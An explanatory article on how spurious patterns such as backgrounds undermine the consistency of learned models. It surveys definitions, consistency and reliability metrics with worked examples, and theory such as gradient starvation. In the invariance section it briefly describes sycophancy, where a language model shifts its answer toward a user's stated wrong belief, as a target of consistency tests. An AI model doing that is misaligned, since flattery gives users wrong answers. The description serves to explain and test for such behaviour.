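# Consistency of learned models and how spurious patterns undermine it

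## What consistency means, and what a spurious pattern is

In machine learning, a model is consistent about a pattern if it gives the same prediction for every input that contains the pattern. A model that labels photographs is consistent about cows if it predicts "cow" whether the animal is in a meadow or on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes image models that fail to do this. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model can score well by detecting the grass, but it then gives different predictions for a cow on grass and one on a beach. The grass is a spurious pattern, meaning that it goes with the right answer in the training examples but should not decide the answer. Spurious patterns are a common source of inconsistency and are hard to notice, because a model that relies on one can still pass ordinary tests.

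### Models, training and tests

A learned model is a function from inputs to predictions. It might take a photograph and predict a label, or, if it is a language model, take a piece of text such as a question and predict the text that answers it. Developers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, the parameters, and a training procedure adjusts these until the predictions match the right answers as closely as possible on a set of examples, the training data. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, point out that the developer has an ideal function in mind, such as one that would recognise any cow in any surroundings, but that infinitely many functions fit a fixed set of examples perfectly. The developer has only limited control over which of them training produces.

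A pattern is any property that several inputs share, such as "contains a cow", "has a green background" or "asks for the capital of France". The intended pattern is the one that the people who set the task want the predictions to depend on.

To test how well a model has learned, developers usually set aside some randomly chosen examples before training. The random split gives the training and test examples the same distribution, and statisticians call the test examples independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). An i.i.d. test can reveal that a model has only memorised its training examples, but not that it detects grass instead of cows, because the cows in the test photographs also stand on grass. Detecting this problem requires an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, whose examples differ systematically from the training data, such as photographs of cows on sand.

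### The stars and the moons

Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the problem with a toy example, training a small three-layer neural network to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but when position no longer indicated which object was shown, its performance fell to random guessing. It had learned where the objects were but nothing usable about their shape.

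Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over at least two other rules that also fit them. A network could classify the pictures by outline, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account that three of the same researchers wrote in 2020, notes that location and shape are both valid solutions to the problem as set, and that human intuition is the only reason to prefer shape. The network's design also matters. A convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in a picture, could not have learned the location rule. The example is contrived and cannot show how often networks learn unintended rules in practice, but it proves that a network can get a good i.i.d. score without learning the intended rule.

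Geirhos and colleagues use the example to sort decision rules into four classes, each of which lies inside the one before:

1. All possible rules, most of which solve nothing. "Answer 'star' if the picture contains a white pixel" is such a rule, because every picture contains white pixels.
2. Rules that give the right answers on the training data. Some of them depend on accidents of those particular examples and fail on new ones from the same source, which is what the field calls overfitting.
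3. Rules that also pass an i.i.d. test. Outline, location and pixel count all belong here.
4. The intended solution, which goes on working in o.o.d. tests. For stars and moons that is the outline.

A shortcut is a rule that reaches the third class but goes no further. No i.i.d. test can separate it from the intended solution, but a suitable o.o.d. test can. For example, the pixel-count rule fails when the objects vary in size, and the location rule fails when they vary in position. The border between the last two classes is less firm than the list suggests. Geirhos and colleagues write that which solution is intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and for most real tasks nobody can write that solution down, which is why people have models learn from examples instead. A tester can therefore show that a rule is a shortcut, but can hardly show that it is not one, because the rule may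 only have passed the tests someone thought to run.

Animals and students take shortcuts too. Rats at Oxford seemed to navigate a maze by telling colours apart, until the experimenters discovered that they were smelling the paint. In a multiple-choice exam, a student who has memorised a history book may outscore one who understands it.

### Consistency is relative to a pattern

A network is consistent or inconsistent only with respect to a particular pattern. The trained network labels a star at the top right "star" but a star at the top left "moon", so it is inconsistent about shape. It also labels a moon at the top right "star", and would do the same for anything else in that corner, so it is perfectly consistent about location. When people call a model inconsistent without further detail, they generally mean that it is inconsistent about the intended pattern. That inconsistency may result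 from strict consistency about some other pattern that nobody had in mind.

Consistency is also different from correctness. A model that answers "star" to every picture is consistent about shape, location and everything else, but it is wrong about every moon, so agreement between answers doesn't show that they are right. But if two inputs share a pattern that determines the right answer, and the model answers them differently, we know that at least one of its answers is wrong, even if we don't know the right answer.

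Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 language models multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and five rewordings, and measured how often a model chose the same option throughout. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among the larger models, consistency and accuracy rose together (0.79). Lunardi and colleagues suggest that the weak models are too simple to react to the rewording, but concede that this doesn't explain why the most consistent models are so often wrong. The result may have a simpler explanation, which is that some models pick the same option number whatever the question is. Such models would be expected to score alike and close to chance. Four of the 34 models have the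 same accuracy as one another, to two decimal places, on each of the six benchmarks, and they average 24 percent, where blind guessing among four options would get 25.

Much stronger models can be consistently wrong in a less trivial way. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the rewritten question. Models whose judgments agreed more often with what they had produced also repeated more mistakes from a physician-checked catalogue, even after controlling for their scores on a medical exam benchmark (p = 0.036).

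This result calls for caution because it rests on a comparison of ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). Much of the association also depends on one of the twelve tests, in which the model gives a right answer with an incomplete reason and then has to confirm that this is what it gave. A model that tends to answer yes would do well on such tests even if it were not consistent, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated that tendency from consistency. The finding does not show that consistency causes mistakes, but it is enough to rule out treating a model's agreement with itself as a sign that it is right.

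Statisticians and engineers also use the word in other senses. In statistics, an estimator is consistent if its estimates approach the true value as the data grow. In learning theory, a rule is consistent with the training data if it reproduces their labels, as the location rule for stars and moons does. *Consistency Models* (2023) introduced a family of image generators called consistency models because they map every point on a path from image to noise back to the same starting image. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) introduced a consistency measure for judging how faithfully an explanation describes a model. This use is closer to the sense of consistency about a pattern.

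### What makes a pattern spurious

A spurious pattern is one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but should not determine a model's answer. Almost all the disagreement in the literature is about what "should not" means. Bell and Wang collected 200 papers on the subject and analysed 65 of them closely. They found that machine-learning researchers seldom use the criterion from statistics, where a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Researchers instead object to a pattern because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails to generalise, because a human would not use it, or because using it does harm. Often they don't need to choose among these objections because all four apply, as with an X-ray model that recognises the hospital instead of the disease.

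The causal criterion gives a clear test, which is to change one thing, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the other changes. A cow pasted onto sand, for example, is still a cow. Some researchers still define the term this way. *Probing the Probes* (2025) counts a feature as spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it, and *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which deals with the stored memories of AI agents, applies the word to any statistical association that reflects no real causal relationship. In practice, though, a training set is a fixed record of the world, so one cannot intervene on it. Some non-causal correlations are also dependable. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither affects the other, but a model that predicted the tides from the night light might do fairly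 well.

*Competency Problems* (2021) took the most radical position for language, arguing that no single word should carry any information about the right label, and that therefore every correlation between one word and a label is spurious. This includes the correlation between "amazing" and a favourable film review, since a competent reader knows that "amazing" can also appear in an unfavourable one. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with the example "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" might correlate with praise in a collection of reviews, but a reviewer could easily dislike pizza and would be unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" does not change the verdict, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

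Eisenstein made the difference precise with a toy grammar. It pairs pizza with praise and sushi with complaint, each with probability (1 + α)/4, and produces each of the other two pairings with probability (1 − α)/4. At α = 0, the food carries no information about the sentiment. At α = 0.8, nine in ten sentences about pizza are positive, so "pizza" predicts praise well, but swapping the food in any sentence would not change its sentiment.

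Conversely, a word can be causal without being informative. If half of all sentences contain a negation, equally often in praise and in complaint, then "delicious" occurs as often in complaints ("wasn't delicious") as in praise. Neither the adjective nor the negation predicts the sentiment on its own, though changing either one reverses the meaning. Eisenstein recommends targeting words that are informative but not causal, and argues that nobody can identify them without knowledge of the subject. For example, nobody can tell from the data alone that a film's cast has no direct bearing on whether a review of it is favourable.

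Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, further distinguish two kinds of pattern that language researchers had been calling spurious. Some are irrelevant to the label, like the director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", which is just as favourable with another name in it. Others are necessary for the label but not sufficient. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence stating that a difference compounds to a hefty sum over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction, but many sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything. Joshi and colleagues express this distinction with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the word would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into an example that lacked both word and label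 would produce the label. They define a word's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, which makes "not" spurious, although it would not be under the definition in *Probing the Probes*, which is based on necessity.

Which patterns count as spurious determines what consistency we can reasonably require of a model. It is reasonable to require the same prediction whichever director a review mentions, but requiring the same prediction with and without "not" would force the model to make mistakes.

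Relevance, the first of the survey's four criteria, depends explicitly on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses it to define spurious correlation formally. A correlation between a feature of the input and the answer is spurious, however strong, if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The standard example is a set of photographs of land birds and water birds, in which water birds mostly appear in front of water. The background is spurious if the model is meant to sort birds by their own characteristics. If it is meant to sort them by habitat, the background is relevant and the shape of the bird is spurious.

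The definition also distinguishes two origins of spurious patterns. Some correlations exist in the world, as when water birds spend their time near water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the pictures of water birds. More careful collection would remove the signature but not the water. The definition does not explain what makes a feature relevant, and Bell and Wang complain that the literature in general lacks such an account. They reproduce a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, that shows a person holding up a fish. Its only label is "tench", the kind of fish, and the person is irrelevant only because of how the list of labels was chosen.

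The remaining criteria also have gaps. No correlation holds in every conceivable setting, so anyone who appeals to generalisation has to specify which settings matter. Likeness to humans is an odd requirement for a system that is meant to outperform doctors, and a program that screened job applications exactly as human recruiters do would reproduce their prejudices.

The criteria conflict in one of Bell and Wang's cases, a filter for abusive posts. Much online abuse is aimed at minority groups, so mentions of these groups correlate with abuse in the filter's training data. The correlation is real and stable, so it is not spurious by the generalisation criterion. By the causal criterion it looks spurious, since a friendly sentence normally stays friendly when one group's name replaces another's. It is also spurious by the harm criterion, because a filter that relies on it will remove innocent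 posts that contain the word "gay" or "lesbian". Its relevance is arguable, since the target of a remark has some bearing on whether the remark is an attack. Whether relying on it is humanlike depends on the moderator used for comparison, since a careful one would read the whole post and a hurried one might not. A developer who applies the generalisation criterion can leave the filter as it is, but one who applies the harm criterion will want it to be consistent, so that it classifies a sentence the same way whichever group the sentence names.

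## How consistency is defined and measured

Testers measure consistency by comparing a model's predictions on inputs it should treat alike. They may find such inputs in an existing data set, edit one input to make others, or give the model the same input several times. Results from these methods are not interchangeable. *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), a survey of work since 2019, found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. In research on automatic summaries, for example, "factual consistency" means that a summary agrees with its source document, so measuring it does not require comparing two predictions.

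### Agreement among inputs that share a pattern

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, designed their measure for systems that give a prediction together with an explanation. Their example is a program that looks at a photograph of a landscape and predicts "savannah" because the picture "contains a zebra". Write f(x) for the prediction on an input x, and e(x) for the explanation. The local consistency at x is the probability that another input x′, drawn at random from those with the same explanation, gets the same prediction:

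m(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

Global consistency is the average of local consistency, m(x), over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose the program gives the explanation "contains a zebra" for 100 photographs, and predicts savannah for 90 of them and grassland for 10. Local consistency is 0.9 for each of the 90 photographs and 0.1 for each of the 10, so the average for the group is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

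The formula works equally well if e(x) is a pattern the tester chooses instead of an explanation from the system. If the tester groups photographs by the animal they show, the formula measures how consistently the system treats photographs of the same animal.

More than one explanation can apply to the same input, so Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz have a second measure, sufficiency. For example, a photograph might contain both a zebra and a baobab tree, and the program's explanation might mention only the tree. Consistency compares a photograph explained by its zebra only with others explained the same way, while sufficiency compares it with every photograph that contains a zebra, including the one explained by its tree.

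Consistency and sufficiency can differ on real data. In one of their experiments, a model predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and a separate program explained each prediction with a short rule about the record. The program gave the same rule for 2,364 records, and the model predicted the lower income for all of them, so the consistency was 1. But the rule was true of 7,438 records, and the model predicted the lower income for only 7,049 of those, so the sufficiency was 0.95. If no two groups overlap, as when every photograph shows exactly one animal, the two measures are equal. When patterns overlap, consistency about a pattern corresponds to sufficiency, because both count every input that contains the pattern.

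### A worked example: cow or camel

Suppose a classifier has to answer "cow" or "camel" and looks only at the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. The data has equal numbers of cows and camels, and the background matches the animal in 95 percent of the images of each.

If we group the images by background, consistency is 1, because the classifier gives all grass images one label and all sand images the other. If we group them by animal, two randomly drawn cows both get "cow" with probability 0.95² and both get "camel" with probability 0.05², so they get the same label with probability 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905. The figure is the same for camels. The table shows results for the same classifier on other data.

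| Images | Accuracy | Consistency by background | Consistency by animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 95% (as in training) | 95% | 1 | 0.905 |
| Background is random | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Background matches in 5% | 5% | 1 | 0.905 |
| Every background is sand | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Most of the fault does not show on data like the training data. A classifier that recognises the animals but makes a random mistake on one image in twenty would also have an accuracy of 95 percent and a consistency of 0.905. The two classifiers' scores differ only when the backgrounds are shuffled, which leaves the second classifier's scores unchanged but lowers the first's to the level of a coin flip.

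The last two rows show how o.o.d. tests can mislead. Reversing the backgrounds sharply lowers accuracy but doesn't change consistency, because the classifier now makes the same mistake about nearly every cow. It labels every animal in a desert a camel, so its predictions there are perfectly consistent. A consistency score can therefore reveal reliance on the background only if the background varies among images of the same animal.

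Another common measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among all combinations of label and spurious pattern. Here the combinations are cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The classifier gets every image right in two of these groups and every image wrong in the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0 even on the training data. To calculate it, someone has to think of the background as a possible spurious pattern, label it, and find enough images of camels on grass.

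Consistency can also be read as a measure of how well the pattern alone predicts the model's answer. Suppose someone knows only that an image contains a cow, and guesses the classifier's answer by drawing at random from its past answers for cow images. The guess is right 90.5 percent of the time, which is the consistency. The best strategy, always guessing the most common answer, would be right 95 percent of the time. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz show that the random guesser's error, here 9.5 percent, is never more than twice the error of the best strategy.

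### The choice of data and the size of the sample

Both measures depend on how often each kind of input occurs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz remark that an explanation of an animal recogniser may reasonably ignore marsupials if people use it in North America, but not if they use it in Australia. They also split the census records into two populations with different shares of high earners and compared four explanation methods on each. Anchors had the highest consistency in the first population (0.934) and SHAP in the second (0.885). A consistency score measured at one hospital or on one set of exam questions may therefore not hold for another.

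To estimate the score from a sample, the tester finds, for each input, the share of other inputs in the same group that got the same prediction, then averages these shares. An input that is alone in its group has no others to compare with, and the estimator counts it as zero. With many small groups, this makes the estimate far too low. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz tried the estimator on a decision tree, which sorts inputs into "leaves" by a series of questions, and used each leaf as a group. The true consistency was 1, but with 2,048 leaves the estimate didn't reach 0.9 until the sample had 4,300 records.

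If every input is in a group of its own, no estimator can measure consistency, because a system with a consistency of 1 and another with a consistency of 0.5 can provably look identical on any finite sample. This is a practical problem for language, where a benchmark may contain just one question that asks for the capital of France. The usual solution is to write more questions that ask for the same thing.

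### Invariance and equivariance

A tester who makes new inputs by editing old ones needs to know what each edit should do to the prediction. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two cases. Let g be an edit that turns an input x into g(x). A model f is invariant under the edit if, for every x,

f(g(x)) = f(x)

Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to shift their answers towards what the user seems to believe. A tester might ask for the capital of France, then ask again and add "I think it's Lyon." This is a meaning-preserving edit, one that doesn't change the right answer, so the model's answer should stay the same.

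Other edits ought to change the prediction in a definite way. A model is equivariant under g if

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

where g′ is the matching change to the prediction. Suppose the model judges statements true or false, and g negates a statement. Then g′ swaps "true" and "false". Invariance is the special case in which g′ does nothing. Equivariance makes it possible to test words like "not", which invariance tests have to leave alone.

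Equivariance tests also catch a model that answers "true" to everything, which passes every invariance test but fails the negation test on every statement.

Pres and colleagues extend the idea from edits to any relation between inputs. They imagine teaching a language model that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. The model should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period, because the two statements conflict. Their rule is that contradictory statements should get opposite verdicts. This is too strong in general, because two contradictory statements can both be false, as with "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is in Italy." The rule works in their example because the model has already accepted one statement as true.

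### A formal definition of a spurious feature

If a model is not invariant under an edit that it should ignore, its predictions depend on something they should not depend on. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define that something in terms of probability. They divide the input into a core feature and a remainder, and call the remainder spurious if it meets two conditions:

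- In training, it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. Someone who already knows the core feature could still predict the label better by looking at the remainder.
- In deployment, it carries no such information. Once the core feature is known, the remainder is independent of the label.

An X-ray model that recognises the hospital fits this definition. If a shadow on the lung is ambiguous, the hospital helps predict whether the patient is sick when some hospitals have many more sick patients than others. It doesn't help in a new group of hospitals that all have the same rate of disease.

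Tanaka and colleagues applied the definition to models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a numerical problem. Some of these algorithms search for the lowest value using only the order of the values they find, not the distances between them. Stretching or squeezing the scale of the values without changing their order therefore doesn't affect how these algorithms behave, so it shouldn't change the prediction either. The researchers stretched their test problems at random. A model that used all the available features had an R² (roughly, the share of the variation that the predictions account for) of 0.85 on the original problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both. The first model's lead on the original problems came at least partly from information that the algorithms never use. This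 test is unusually clean because the right answer provably stays the same, whereas with reworded questions someone has to judge whether it does.

This definition misses the cow and camel example. The animal fully determines the label, so once we know the animal, the background adds no information about the label in training or deployment. The first condition therefore fails, and the background does not count as spurious. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that several standard tests have this form. For example, in a collection of celebrity photographs used to study hair colour, the hair itself determines the label. Models still learn shortcuts on such data, even though they could fit it perfectly without them.

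One might save the definition by taking the core feature to be what the model can so far detect of the animal, instead of the animal itself, but then whether the grass is spurious depends on the model and how far it has been trained, not only on the data. The grass does help a half-trained network that cannot yet tell a cow's outline from a camel's.

### Scoring one question in several wordings

Testers often measure a language model's consistency by rewording a question several times and marking each answer right or wrong. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) defined strict accuracy as the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every wording, and best-case accuracy as the share that it answers correctly in at least one. Their reliability gap is best-case accuracy minus strict accuracy.

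The following made-up results are for ten questions in four wordings, A to D.

| Question | A | B | C | D | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 (each) | right | right | right | right | 4 of 4 |
| 7 | right | wrong | right | right | 3 of 4 |
| 8 | right | right | wrong | right | 3 of 4 |
| 9 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 1 of 4 |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 of 4 |
| **Accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** | **70%** | **80%** | **77.5%** |

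The model gave 31 right answers out of 40, so its average accuracy is 77.5 percent. Its strict accuracy is 60 percent, since it got only the first six of the ten questions right in every wording. Its best-case accuracy is 90 percent, since question 10 is the only one it never got right. The reliability gap is best-case accuracy minus strict accuracy, or 30 percentage points. It always equals the share of questions with both right and wrong answers, here questions 7, 8 and 9, because only those questions count toward best-case accuracy but not strict accuracy.

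The flip rate is the share of cases in which an edit changes the prediction. Many researchers count only changes from right to wrong, and the result then depends on what they divide by. When the wording changes from A to B, the model's answer to question 7 goes from right to wrong and its answer to question 9 goes from wrong to right. If changes in both directions count, two of the ten questions flipped, or 20 percent. Of the eight questions the model got right under A, it got one wrong under B, or 12.5 percent. Faghih and colleagues also divide by the number of questions the model first got right, but they compare the original answer with the majority verdict across the wordings. A single stray answer doesn't change the majority, so their flip rate starting from A is zero.

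The same table is enough to compute Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz's consistency, with each question as a group and "right" or "wrong" as the prediction. Faghih and colleagues report its complement, the probability that two randomly drawn wordings of a question get different results. For question 7, that is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. This formula allows the same wording to be drawn twice, which always counts as agreement. If the two wordings must be different, three of the six possible pairs disagree, so the probability is 0.5. Averaged over all ten questions, consistency is about 0.89 if repeats are allowed and 0.85 if they are not. The difference shrinks as the number of wordings grows.

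Strict and best-case accuracy also depend on the number of wordings, and adding more does not remove this dependence. Each new wording gives the model another chance to fail or succeed, so strict accuracy cannot rise and best-case accuracy cannot fall as wordings are added. Reliability gaps from a study with four wordings and a study with nine are therefore not comparable.

Faghih and colleagues interpret best-case accuracy as a sign of knowledge that the model has but does not always retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to name a capital city correctly by luck. That is reasonable for open questions, but not for multiple-choice ones. A model that picked at random among four options would answer at least one of four wordings correctly 68 percent of the time, and all four correctly 0.4 percent of the time. Its reliability gap would be 68 points even if it had no relevant knowledge.

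### Repeated attempts at the same task

A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution. Faghih and colleagues turned this randomness off so that only the wording of the question could change the answer. Other researchers leave it on and measure its effect.

For programming tasks, researchers had used a score called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. This makes sense if automatic checks can pick out the program that works. It makes less sense for an airline's booking system, where a wrong first attempt may cancel someone's flight. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for AI agents, therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability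 p each time, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k

In practice p is unknown, so the tester runs the task n times, counts c successes, and estimates pass^k as the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. With three successes in four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5. Squaring the success rate instead gives 0.5625. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average because it in effect counts some runs twice.

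They also stress that one must compute these scores for each task before averaging. In Yao and colleagues' results, for example, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on about 61 percent of attempts at the retail tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on about 2 percent of them (0.61^8). The actual figure was about 25 percent, because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

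pass^k resembles strict accuracy, but the attempts in pass^k are repetitions of one task and the versions in strict accuracy are different wordings. A model with its randomness switched off gives the same answer every time to the same text, and may still change its answer when the text changes. τ-bench lies somewhere between, because a second language model plays the customer and phrases the request differently in each run.

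Both scores also mix consistency with correctness. An agent that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent but has a pass^k of zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) separates the two by scoring each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. This is the probability that two attempts have the same outcome, p² + (1 − p)², rescaled to range from 0 to 1 instead of 0.5 to 1. With few runs, the score tends to be too high, because an agent that succeeds half the time will seldom split its runs exactly evenly. Over five runs, its expected score is 0.2 instead of 0.

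Repeating a task also reduces uncertainty less than one might expect from the number of runs. Milletarì and Kundu show that more runs per task reduce the variance in an average success rate that comes from chance in individual runs, but only more tasks reduce the variance that comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, but the correct figure for a wider population of similar tasks was 0.073. The same reasoning applies to rewordings, so the 40 answers in the table above are evidence about only ten questions.

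### Why accuracy cannot stand in for consistency

Comparing accuracies is not enough to measure consistency, because a model can have the same accuracy on two wordings even if its results on individual questions change. In the table, wordings A, B and D all have an accuracy of 80 percent. The model's result did not change on any question between A and D, but it changed on two out of ten between A and B.

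Suppose a model has the same accuracy a under each of two wordings of a set of questions, where a is at least one half. It gets a share 1 − a of the questions wrong under each wording. The share of questions on which correctness differs can be anywhere from 0, if the model misses the same questions both times, to 2(1 − a), if the two sets of mistakes don't overlap. At an accuracy of 90 percent, correctness might differ on no questions or on as many as one in five. If a were below one half, the two sets of mistakes would have to overlap, so the share could not reach 2(1 − a).

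Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) proved the corresponding result for two separately trained models in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. The share of predictions on which the models disagree is at most the sum of their error rates, and it can be zero however many mistakes they make. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) gives a similar bound on conflicts between the best model and a rival that is nearly as accurate.

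The difference in accuracy between two wordings gives the minimum share of questions on which correctness changed. If accuracy falls from 90 to 85 percent, correctness must have changed on at least 5 percent of the questions, but it may have changed on as many as 25 percent. The possible range is narrow only when accuracy is very high. If accuracy is 99 percent under both wordings, correctness can differ on no more than 2 percent of questions.

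Faghih and colleagues found such a case in practice, where the original answers and the majority answers were equally accurate but gave different verdicts on 23 percent of the questions. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. By that measure, going from wording A to wording B would earn a perfect score.

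## Theory: why training settles on the wrong pattern

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the training data. Relying on a spurious pattern can lower the loss as much as relying on the intended one. Sometimes the spurious pattern predicts the answer better, and then even the model with the lowest possible loss relies on it. But networks also rely on spurious patterns when the intended pattern predicts the answer perfectly, which is harder to explain. Theorists have found several mechanisms that could cause this, though they have proved most of them only for linear models or two-layer networks. They usually call a pattern a feature, and the intended pattern the core feature.

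### When the shortcut is the best solution

Suppose a model must choose between two equally common labels and can use two features. The core feature agrees with the label in 90 percent of the training examples, and the spurious feature agrees in 95 percent. Suppose also that the features are independent given the label, so a cow with a misleading shape is no more likely than any other cow to stand on sand.

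The best predictor adds up the evidence on a logarithmic scale. A feature that is right 90 percent of the time favours its label by odds of 9 to 1, which gives it a weight of ln 9 = 2.20. One that is right 95 percent of the time favours its label by 19 to 1, for a weight of ln 19 = 2.94. If c and s are the core and spurious features, each either +1 or −1, the log-odds of the label +1 are

2.20c + 2.94s

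When the core and spurious features agree, the label they indicate is correct 99.4 percent of the time. They conflict in 14 percent of examples, and the model then always follows the spurious feature, which has the larger weight. This is the right policy for this data because the spurious feature is correct in 68 percent of the conflicts. The core feature affects only the model's confidence, not the label it predicts.

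The table shows how this predictor performs when the spurious feature becomes less reliable. It also gives the predictor's consistency about the core feature.

| How often the spurious feature agrees with the label | Accuracy, both features | Accuracy, core feature alone | Consistency about the core feature, both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% | 90% | 0.76 |
| 50% (random) | 50% | 90% | 0.5 |
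| 5% (reversed) | 5% | 90% | 0.76 |

A developer who chooses between the two models by i.i.d. accuracy will pick the one that fails elsewhere, because it scores five points higher. A different training procedure would not help if it still maximized accuracy on this data, but more evidence about the intended pattern would. With a second core feature, equally reliable and independent of the first, the two core features would have a combined weight of 4.39 and would outweigh the spurious feature whenever they agreed with each other.

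*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists noisy core features as one reason models learn shortcuts. But Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that noise can't explain why networks also learn shortcuts when the core feature always predicts the label correctly, as shape does for cows and camels.

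### Gradient starvation

One explanation is that a network stops learning once it fits the training data. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for two labels is ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the model's score in favour of the right label. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each example's influence on that change is proportional to 1/(1 + e^z), the probability the model gives to the wrong label. This factor is 0.5 when the model gives both labels equal probability, and 0.01 when it gives the right label 99 percent. An example classified that confidently therefore has a fiftieth of the influence it had at equal probability, whichever feature made the model confident.

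Suppose two features both always match the label, but the spurious one is three times as large, so the input is (3, 1) for one label and (−3, −1) for the other. A linear model starts with both weights at zero. The gradient for the first weight is always three times the gradient for the second, so the first weight stays three times as large. Because its input is also three times as large, the spurious feature contributes nine times as much to the score. By the time the model gives the right label a probability of 99 percent, the score is 4.6, with 4.14 from the spurious feature and 0.46 from the core feature. If the model had been trained on the core feature alone, that feature's contribution would eventually have reached 4.6. If the spurious feature now reverses, the score becomes −3.68 and the model gives the wrong label a probability of about 98 percent, even though the core feature still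 matches the right one.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They showed that a feature present in every example of a class slows the learning of one present in only some of them. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues gave a general definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), using the strength of features rather than their frequency. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples.

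The proof covers two labels, two weakly coupled features, and networks so wide that their output is approximately a linear function of their parameters. This last condition, called the neural tangent kernel regime, makes the mathematics tractable but leaves out how ordinary networks form new internal features during training.

Pezeshki and colleagues also demonstrated starvation in a small, ordinary network with one hidden layer of 500 units, trained to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting) did not restore the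 curved boundary.

They compare the situation to a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can get every move in the book right by following the arrows. After that, its errors are too small for it to learn chess from them, even though the book still contains all the information it needs to do so.

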